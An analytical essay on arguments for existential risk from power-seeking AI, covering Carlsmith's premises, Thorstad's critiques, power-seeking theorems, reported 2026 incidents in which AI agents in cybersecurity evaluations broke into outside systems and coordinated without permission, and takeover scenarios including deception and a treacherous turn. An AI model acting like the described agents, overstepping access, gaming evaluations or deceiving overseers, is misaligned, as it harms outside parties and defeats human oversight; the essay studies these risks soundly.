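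The example of the company supports the orthogonality thesis by showing that a complex mind can have a simple goal. It does not refute Cegłowski, who claimed only that complex minds are likely to have complex motives. To answer him, a defender has to say what kinds of minds people will probably build. Gray's remarks about laziness and profit do this, but the remark about laziness assumes that developers specify a goal mathematically, which is not how most present systems get their goals.

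The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected to the thesis itself. According to Bales and colleagues, Müller and Cannon accept that skill at finding means to an end could be combined with any goal, but they think a truly general intelligence would also reflect on its goals and revise them. The obvious reply is that many intelligent people have threatened huge numbers of others without reflecting on their own goals in this way.

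If the orthogonality thesis is true, it rules out the hope that any sufficiently intelligent machine must also be good, but it settles little else. Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with the point that safety depends on the particular goals future systems will have, which human intentions, training data and technical limits will all constrain. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence could therefore both be true of goals in general but irrelevant to the machines people build. For the rest of their case, Ngo and Carlsmith need evidence about training, such as the boat race and the shields.

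The premises do not require a single-minded machine, since money and computing power may help a system with twenty motives pursue most of them. Carlsmith also answered the argument about the roommate directly, arguing that what people do depends on their abilities and circumstances as well as their goals. Most people do not try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and the chance of success is small, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Presumably the roommate would too, so his idleness is poor evidence about a machine that could gain power with little effort. The comparison is limited, though, because taking power from humanity would hurt people and picking up a cheque does not.

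### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad, who had earlier put numbers on Carlsmith's premises as a reviewer, made this difference the centre of his paper of June 2026. He thought that Bostrom's standard statement of instrumental convergence ran two claims together, and that the argument for catastrophe needs a third:

- **Goal Realization.** Some things, such as power, would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
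- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, with existentially catastrophic results.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is true of him and money, yet it does not predict that he will rob the bank. To infer Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, a defender has to add a claim about what else the agent values and how much it would sacrifice for power.

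The step from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a further argument about degree. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, and not only because they would fail.

A defender can reply that Thorstad's scruples are among his goals, and that a misaligned machine is one whose goals have gone wrong. Thorstad answers that a machine's goals could go wrong without going wrong enough to cause a catastrophe. A machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it outweighs that harm. The known failures are much milder and often come from very simple systems. Thorstad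 mentions a system that learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests.

Thorstad also ran a small experiment based on an example from Stuart Russell, who had imagined a superintelligent machine that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving people tumours to test cures. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concluded that developers will not have to give such systems crude goals that they then take literally.

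This is a good reply to stories about genies and to anyone who thinks advanced AI will misunderstand its instructions. It is a weaker reply to Carlsmith, who expected capable systems to understand what people want but doubted whether they would pursue it for its own sake. In an example he took from the philosopher Toby Ord, people train clever agents to get bananas. The agents might come to understand exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well as long as this earned them bananas, while caring only about the bananas. We cannot tell from a model's answer to a hypothetical question whether it is this kind of agent or one that cares about what it says it values.

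Thorstad is right that defenders have not shown that misalignment will usually be severe, but Carlsmith may not need quite as much as Thorstad asks for. Premise 4 requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power, and premise 5 concerns their combined effect. Many systems that each sought a moderate amount of power might together take more from people than any one of them sought. An argument for a 5% or 10% risk can also survive if Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is unlikely, as long as it is not *very* unlikely.

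### A theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to prove that machines will tend to seek power. The best-known result is from "Optimal policies tend to seek power" (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. A small example conveys the idea. Suppose an agent can be in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. At the start it can switch itself off, after which it can never do anything else, or it can stay on and move freely between the rooms. Now give the three states rewards of 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to do this, and an agent that cares about the long run will choose as follows:

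| Reward for being off | Reward for room A | Reward for room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

None of these agents values being on for its own sake, but staying on is best in four cases out of six because it leaves two states that could be the best one, while switching off leaves one. With nine rooms, switching off would be best in only one case out of ten.

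Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version. They measured an agent's power in a state by how well it could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. Suppose one choice leads to a set of options that includes a copy of everything another choice offers, with the states relabelled. Then, if the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Being switched off leaves an agent with no options, so most rewards favour avoiding it. They also conjectured that agents that plan far ahead will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

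Thorstad accepts the mathematics but objects to using it to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which would help explain why people could not stop a machine already trying to disempower them, but not why the machine would try. "Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and a machine that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in this sense.

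He next objects that the result depends on how one describes the options. Suppose the designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still only two rooms, the best state will be in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning as before, most agents will go there. If that is true, the danger is easy to remove. If it is false, because a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states was a bad way to predict what the agent would do.

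Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about how a machine will turn out by counting reward functions. He imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street, whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder. Most ways of shuffling the values he places on these outcomes would make him a criminal, but it isn't luck that he is not one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Garfinkel had made a similar point with his example of aeroplane windows. Training does not assign goals at random either, so the theorem bears on real machines only when combined with the evidence about proxies and misgeneralisation.

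### Tarsney's defence

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the sceptics have exposed a gap in the argument, but that part of it can be repaired. His paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) responds to an earlier paper by Thorstad and to Dmitri Gallow, who had argued that some goals are instrumentally convergent but that power is not one of them. Tarsney defines power in terms of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He then considers an agent with random goals, so that nobody can say in advance which outcomes it will prefer. This agent always chooses the lottery with the best expected result by its own standards.

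If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, this agent is more likely to choose the first. If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Extra money or computing power might roughly widen the range in this way. Survival fits too, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it.

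Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no ranking of positions by power can cover all such cases and still predict what an agent with random goals will probably choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one in four and leave the rest at one in twelve each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will prefer the first position, because ruling that outcome out guarantees a good result. An agent that likes only one outcome will prefer the second, because it gives that outcome a one in four chance instead of one in nine. Which position gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on its goals.

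The prediction of power-seeking is stronger when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Almost any goal would make that attractive, unless the agent expected to do very well without it or to lose a lot by trying. In a world of many rivals, where no agent can gain such power and trying is dangerous, instrumental convergence may predict little. The case for premise 4 therefore depends partly on a question that belongs to premise 5, whether AI systems could get far enough ahead of everyone else.

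Tarsney acknowledges what he has left out. His agents always maximise expected utility, a model that Carlsmith tried not to rely on. A real machine might strongly dislike seeking power. Gaining power does not always take it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, all of them have absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney also gives no argument that the goals of real machines will be anything like random.

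Tarsney gives a good proof of something close to Goal Realization, and of Goal Pursuit for agents with random goals. He does not prove Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, or claim to. But he remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### The evidence in 2023

Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) examined what researchers had observed by then, drawing on a literature review and interviews with six AI researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk. Hadshar acknowledged that the sample was small and included no sceptics.

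The evidence for specification gaming was strong. One database had more than 70 examples, mostly from games and other artificial settings, but some from ordinary use. A health-care algorithm in use in 2019, for instance, predicted patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, the algorithm rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. However, none of the examples was catastrophic.

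The evidence for goal misgeneralisation was weaker. All the examples Hadshar found were demonstrations, some of them crude. In one, researchers trained an agent only on mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to that corner whether or not the cheese was there. Researchers also could not see what goal such a system had learned, or whether it had learned a goal at all rather than just a bad habit.

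Hadshar found strong conceptual arguments for power-seeking but hardly any observations of it. Language models sometimes produced text about wanting to avoid being shut down, but they may only have been imitating text written by people. There was no public example of an AI system seeking power in the real world because of misaligned goals. Some researchers she interviewed thought the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to seek power. She called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive". She also treated the formal proofs as support for the argument, but Thorstad's objections mean they deserve less weight than she gave them.

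### The incidents of 2026

There are now public examples. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", the independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating without permission, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

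Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four incidents, which exclude a separate one reported by UK government testers.

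A warning shot is an early, containable case of an AI system seeking power or evading limits, from which people could learn. OpenAI used the term for the break-in, according to a November 2026 report in the Los Angeles Times, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards". The break-in also fits Carlsmith's account of power-seeking. His examples include hacking, gaining unauthorised sources of information and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems, and the OpenAI agents did all of these. If METR is right about their motive, they did so for a fairly modest end, as instrumental convergence predicts.

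The Anthropic cases are less clear. Carlsmith did not count a system's mistakes as misalignment, and a model that believes it is in a simulation may just be mistaken. But Anthropic found that the models had evidence that they were not in a simulation and discounted it. A system that cared enough about not harming outsiders would presumably have checked. I would also call these warning shots, but weaker ones, because the models were acting at least partly on what the testers had told them.

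In Thorstad's terms, the incidents are evidence for Goal Pursuit in some real systems. They also weaken what he inferred from his conversation with GPT-4o, because current models can explain why nobody should break into a stranger's computers, yet some did so while working on a task. Neither investigation's conclusions about motives suggest that the systems were pursuing lasting control over anyone, so the incidents do not directly support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They also happened in cybersecurity tests, where attacking computers is part of the work, so they may be a poor guide to how the same models behave in other work, such as accounting.

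Two leading developers failed to prevent these incidents despite having strong reasons to avoid them. This is some reason to put the probability of Carlsmith's premise 3 above his 40%, but not far above it, because better isolation might have prevented the break-ins without any change to the models' goals. The incidents support premise 4 less. It concerns deployed systems, not systems under test, and requires more than $1 trillion of damage, far more than these incidents caused. It also depends on whether developers correct the problem after such warnings.

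## The premise about permanent disempowerment, and whether it needs an intelligence explosion

Carlsmith's premise 5 describes a future in which misaligned systems keep gaining power until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost it. The break-ins of 2026 did not go that far, since people were still in control afterwards. Premise 6 is that such a loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Ngo's fourth premise, that misaligned machines would gain control of humanity's future, is much the same claim.

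None of these premises mentions an intelligence explosion, the main target of the critics in 2016 and 2017, but the argument could still depend on one. If people could lose control only through an intelligence explosion, then the critics' objections to it, if correct, would still defeat the argument.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in detail against an intelligence explosion in his November 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He attacked the idea of a "seed AI", a machine slightly better than people at general problem-solving that would set off the explosion. Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, answered the essay passage by passage for MIRI that December. He wrote that he was only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion.

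Chollet mainly argued that intelligence depends on its situation. In his view, a brain works only together with a body, an upbringing and a culture, so nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent by improving the brain alone, just as nobody can make a factory produce more by speeding up one conveyor belt. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist.

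Yudkowsky replied that the theorem covers every possible world, including those without patterns, while the real world is full of patterns. Someone predicting the tosses of a possibly biased coin could always give heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular coin. Starting from ignorance and adjusting to the results soon works almost as well for that coin and far better for most others, so it is the more general method. People are more general than octopuses in the same way, which is why people have walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky accepted that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but saw no reason it should need thirty years rather than three days.

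Chollet then argued that if brains determined what people achieve, those with the highest IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and take over the world, which they don't. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than normal, so his career is little evidence of what a machine with such advantages could do. Yudkowsky compared Chollet's inference to concluding that no human could reach the Moon because the smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets.

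Chollet also argued that civilisation builds AI, through billions of brains and their books and computers, and that a single AI could not build something greater than itself, just as a single person could not. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. This disproves the general claim that no single machine can outdo civilisation, but it is weak evidence about AI research. The rules of Go are completely known and simulating a game takes very little computation, whereas AI researchers have to run experiments on expensive computers.

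Chollet also argued that self-improving systems are already everywhere and do not explode. Better robots help to make better robots, and a larger empire has more soldiers to expand with. Science also builds on itself, but he thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science. He blamed bureaucracy and the need to teach every new person from the beginning, whereas machines could copy what they know. He disagreed about the world economy, which has grown exponentially, and added that some feedback loops, such as the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, are much faster than others.

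Chollet's last argument was that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. He did not think human brains had ever been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but still have to wait for their computers, and suggested that progress might then be 50 times faster. This concedes a good deal to Chollet, since bottlenecks would remove 95% of the extra speed. But most people would still call 50 years of AI research in one year an explosion.

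Chollet's claim that exceptional intelligence does not by itself bring exceptional power bears on premise 5 even if there is never an intelligence explosion. It is a fair objection to stories in which an AI escapes confinement by intelligence alone, but in Carlsmith's argument people deploy the systems and give them access to money, computers and customers. Chollet also expected AI systems to contribute to civilisation, which would use them to build more capable ones. Machines could therefore end up doing most of the important work in the future he described, even without a seed AI.

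### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had expressed the dispute about growth as a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. A more intelligent system can contribute more of the effort itself, so optimization power rises as the system improves. Whether this produces an intelligence explosion depends on how recalcitrance changes.

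Sebastian Benthall, then at Berkeley's School of Information, posted *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall 2015) online in February 2017, in the middle of the dispute, though its copyright notice is dated 2015. The paper works through two of the possibilities. Intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Bostrom also considered a third possibility, in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

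For example, suppose a system has an intelligence of 10 on some scale and makes all its own improvements, so that its optimization power equals its intelligence. In each round, its intelligence increases by its optimization power divided by its recalcitrance. Recalcitrance starts at 10, so the first gain is always 1.

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds |
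|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with intelligence | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Stays at 10 | 16.1 | 25.9 | 41.8 |
| Falls as intelligence rises (100 ÷ intelligence) | 18.0 | 61.3 | about 162,000 |

After five rounds the three systems are still fairly close, so early measurements may not reveal which kind of growth is under way. In one case between the rows, recalcitrance rises more slowly than intelligence, and the gains still get bigger each round. A critic therefore has to show that improvements get harder fast enough to stop the gains from growing.

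Benthall thought rising recalcitrance was plausible because a system would find the easy improvements first. He supported this with an analysis of prediction, a skill that almost every goal requires. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Its calculations can't be more accurate than perfect or faster than the hardware allows. The only intelligent way for it to choose better starting assumptions is to learn from data, which it has to get from the outside world. Benthall concluded that a system could not go very far by rewriting its own code, and would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

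He rightly called this argument indecisive. Knowing that accuracy has a limit does not show how close present systems are to it. AI companies also buy enormous amounts of hardware and data, so a system does not have to rely only on rewriting its code to improve. His summary of Bostrom included a premise that Cegłowski and Kelly had left off their lists, that a machine's goals would probably conflict with human values. But he gave no separate argument for inferring that the risk of catastrophe would be much lower without an intelligence explosion.

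### Thorstad on whether progress gets harder

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gathered historical evidence that recalcitrance usually rises. He argued against a strong hypothesis, that self-improving machines will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

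Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new US-approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but only because huge increases in labour and money made up for an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom had used roughly the same trend to suggest that recalcitrance might fall, assuming that effort had stayed constant. Thorstad argued that because effort had grown, the trend is evidence that recalcitrance rises.

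He also pointed out that if one-tenth of a process cannot speed up, that bottleneck limits the whole process to a tenfold speedup, even if the rest can speed up without limit. And in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad makes a strong case against growth that continues towards infinity, but a weaker one against a short burst. A process that speeds up tenfold and then meets a bottleneck would still fit a decade of progress into a year, though it is not a singularity in his sense. Carlsmith defined an intelligence explosion as explosive growth for some period, which is a much easier condition to meet than Thorstad's.

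The evidence from performance also depends on the scale. In chess, each additional hundred rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by the same factor, so a rating that rises in a straight line can describe an advantage that grows exponentially. Thorstad challenged defenders to name a measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially, and METR's "time horizon" is now such a measure. It tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and it has been doubling at fairly regular intervals.

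### AI research by AI in 2026

The critics of 2017 had to draw their evidence from empires, drugs and microchips because AI systems contributed little to AI research. By September 2026 this had changed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly helping to build their successors. Anthropic proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power.

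Whether this feedback could become explosive depends partly on what progress needs. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines data on leading models' capabilities and the computing power developers used to train them, which lets the group estimate how much of the improvement came from more computing power and how much from better software.

If better ideas contribute most to progress, machines that produce ideas could accelerate it a great deal, as Yudkowsky expected in the 2017 dispute. If researchers need scarce computers to test those ideas, hardware will hold progress back, as Chollet and Benthall expected.

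The strength of the feedback is hard to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually good access to the company. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

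Progress has accelerated at least once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's index of capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A new training method can speed up progress without machines doing any of the research, so this acceleration is not good evidence of an intelligence explosion.

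So AI now helps to improve AI, but people are still involved, and outsiders can't tell whether the feedback will lead to an intelligence explosion or fade. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because alignment is still so uncertain. A leading AI company now treats what Chollet called impossible as something it has to prevent. This makes it more important to know how much of the case for AI risk depends on an intelligence explosion.

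### Five kinds of take-off

Part of the difficulty is that people use "take-off" for several different things. Carlsmith separated five of them.

| Kind of take-off | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fast | Capability rises to a much higher level in very little time |
| Discontinuous | It rises much faster than past trends would have led people to predict |
| Concentrated | One actor or AI system ends up with far more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else |
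| Intelligence explosion | AI helps to improve AI, and this feedback causes explosive growth for at least some time |
| Recursive self-improvement | One AI system improves itself and uses each gain to make the next |

These need not occur together. Progress could be fast without surprising anyone who had followed the trend, and it could be fast in many companies at once, so that none got far ahead. It could also be fast without any feedback, for example if people discovered much better software when the hardware to run it on a huge scale already existed. And a system might improve itself repeatedly but gain less each time, like Chalmers's machine whose gains keep halving.

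Chollet, Benthall and Thorstad all argued against recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion it was supposed to cause. A decisive strategic advantage depends more directly on a concentrated take-off, which could result from an intelligence explosion or from other causes. Carlsmith thought all five could make an important difference to the risk, but he assumed none of them.

### Losing control without a take-off of any of these kinds

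As an alternative to one dominant machine, Carlsmith describes many misaligned systems with similar abilities that compete and sometimes cooperate. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. People could be in a similar position if nearly all the most capable AI systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most of the world's scientific and economic growth.

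Such systems could begin without violence, by earning money from useful services, hiring people, influencing politics and gaining control of automated factories. They could also hack into computers and run more copies of themselves. Carlsmith also described obstacles. A system that outperforms the best individual may still lose to a large organisation with good technology. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. People would also have defences that did not exist in 2021, including other AI systems that did what people wanted.

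He therefore expected people to stop many attempts. A laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. More serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws or international bans. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States built far fewer nuclear power stations than they otherwise would have, and most of the world has avoided cloning people.

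But Carlsmith did not think warning shots would be enough, even if progress were gradual. People may notice a problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Some developers may also carry on regardless, because they think the risk is small or because safer systems cost more and would put them behind their competitors. Carlsmith compared this to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and scientists began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

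Misaligned systems might also make a treacherous turn years after deployment, once other failures had disrupted society enough to make the attempt worthwhile. People might agree to share power with systems they could no longer remove, but Carlsmith doubted that this would last, since the systems would have reasons to keep increasing their share.

Thorstad welcomed arguments that do without the singularity hypothesis but thought that dropping it made them harder to complete. He argued that slower progress gives rivals time to catch up, so no system is likely to end up ruling alone. Carlsmith's premise 5 already allows for this, because it is about what all the systems do together. Thorstad's more serious objection is that Bostrom's superintelligence had almost unlimited abilities, whereas Carlsmith's systems have hacking, money and persuasion. He thought a much longer argument was needed to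 show that these could cause an existential catastrophe, since even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of one.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is not quite fair, because premise 5 requires only that people lose power, not that they die. But Thorstad is right that Carlsmith mostly lists ways to gain power and does not follow any of them through to permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith admitted that these futures would involve too many actors and feedback loops for anyone to analyse in detail. His 40% for premise 5 is a judgement about how well the world would respond, and readers who trust institutions more than he does can reasonably choose a lower number.

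### Why speed still matters

Carlsmith agreed that people would find it harder to correct failures if AI capability rose very rapidly, because they would have less time to learn from each failure and society would be in greater upheaval. A lead of a few months would also be a bigger advantage. A company six months ahead has a slightly better product if AI improves slowly, but it may be a decade's progress ahead of everyone if AI improves as much in six months as it used to in ten years.

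Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought that correction would be relatively easy without a sudden intelligence explosion, unless many systems deceived people for a long time and then all turned on them together. He expected rival systems to hold one another in check, and people to have better cybersecurity, control over computing power, and help from AI and other new technology. For a reader who agrees with him, an intelligence explosion is close to a hidden premise, because it is one of only two ways people are likely to be permanently disempowered.

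Nate Soares, another reviewer, thought Carlsmith much too optimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he wrote that much of his thinking revolved around decisive strategic advantage. In his example, an AI system designs microscopic machines that spread silently into every human bloodstream and then kill everybody at once. He thought the only serious obstacle to building such machines was the quality of thought required, since living cells already contain the molecular equipment and anyone with an internet connection can pay laboratories to make things.

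Soares expected thought of this quality to arrive suddenly. A microscopic machine whose design is 90% right does not do 90% of the damage. Similarly, 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers could achieve a lot that a million hours of work by six-year-olds could not. AI systems might therefore go very quickly from being unable to threaten people to being able to kill them all. If so, few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, and people will get few large warning shots.

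Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds fairly convincing but doubted the rest. The first aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years more. Similarly, an AI that could *almost* build such machines would probably do some impressive things first, and people would notice. But he said he was considering revising his estimate for premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where people lose control might overlap more than he had assumed.

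They also disagreed about how people would respond to a warning. Soares called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics and predicted that governments would not even stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. He expected them to waste any warning about AI as well. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but thought it very unlikely that an AI would be able to cause one without being able to do worse.

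By December 2026 people had begun to respond to warnings, but only in a small way. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies individually adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, one of the measures Pachocki had suggested. Pretraining loss tracks how well a model predicts text before further training. But Kaplan warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A proposal for voluntary limits supports Carlsmith's view that people will try to correct the problem, but it does not show whether they will succeed.

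Soares's pessimism did not depend much on recursive self-improvement. He agreed that it might quickly make a system more dangerous once people had lost control of it. Before that point, he thought, AI that speeds up AI research might determine whether the final period lasts three months or three years, but this would matter less than how well people had prepared for it. His argument requires a sudden gain in what AI can do to the world, which ordinary progress could produce. Chollet and Benthall could therefore be right about self-improvement without refuting Soares, who was one of the most pessimistic reviewers.

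Some invented figures show how an intelligence explosion can matter to premise 5 without being necessary. Suppose that people would permanently lose control in 70% of cases if capability rose rapidly and in 20% if it rose gradually, and that a rapid rise has a 40% chance. The probability of premise 5 is then:

0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.40

On Carlsmith's numbers, if a critic proved that a rapid rise was impossible, premise 5 would fall to 20% and the total risk would fall from about 5.1% to about 2.6%. The argument would still hold, with half the risk. The remaining risk would be smaller for someone who shares Aschenbrenner's optimism about gradual progress, and larger for someone who shares Soares's pessimism about institutions.

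The critics of 2016 and 2017 were therefore disputing a claim that still matters, but the whole argument no longer depends on an intelligence explosion. Benthall inferred that without an explosion there is much less risk, which follows only if people would correct a slower problem. To refute premise 5, a critic now has to argue directly that they would.

### Would it be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith thought least about premise 6, to which he gave a probability of 95%. Whether it is true depends partly on what the machines would do with their power. Carlsmith's definition of an existential catastrophe loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord's, which counts any new moral agents that people create as part of "humanity". On this view, the long-term future might still be valuable if people lost power to machines that went on to build a wonderful civilisation.

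Some people expect this because they think all sufficiently intelligent minds will discover the right values and act on them. Carlsmith thought this a bad reason, since a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. A more complicated possibility is that intelligent agents learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them. But he thought it unwise to rely on this when the machines would be much more powerful than humans, and the atrocities intelligent humans have committed are not encouraging.

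Aschenbrenner had a better reason for doubt. He thought that systems which escaped correction would probably have values only slightly different from ours, and possibly better ones. He put premise 6 at 50%, and that change alone would cut Carlsmith's total almost in half. Christian Tarsney, who also reviewed the report, raised the possibility that people should have given the machines power and were wrong to refuse.

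Carlsmith thought that advanced AI systems might deserve moral concern and even political rights, and that sharing power with them might be right. But he wanted people to make that choice deliberately and with a good understanding of it. In the scenario of premise 5, AI systems that people no longer control take power without their consent. This is a good reason to avoid the outcome, whatever the systems are like. It does not show that the outcome would destroy most of the future's value, so someone who expects only slight misalignment can accept Carlsmith's first five premises and reject his sixth.

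## What happened when reviewers put a number on each premise

Aschenbrenner's 50% for premise 6 comes from the reviews of Carlsmith's report. Twelve people reviewed it, and most gave a probability for each premise, which Carlsmith listed beside his own in a public spreadsheet. These figures allow an unusually direct test of whether explicit premises help people find out where they disagree. All of them are percentages, and each is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

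| Reviewer | 1. Feasible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Safe ones much harder | 4. Over $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
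| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
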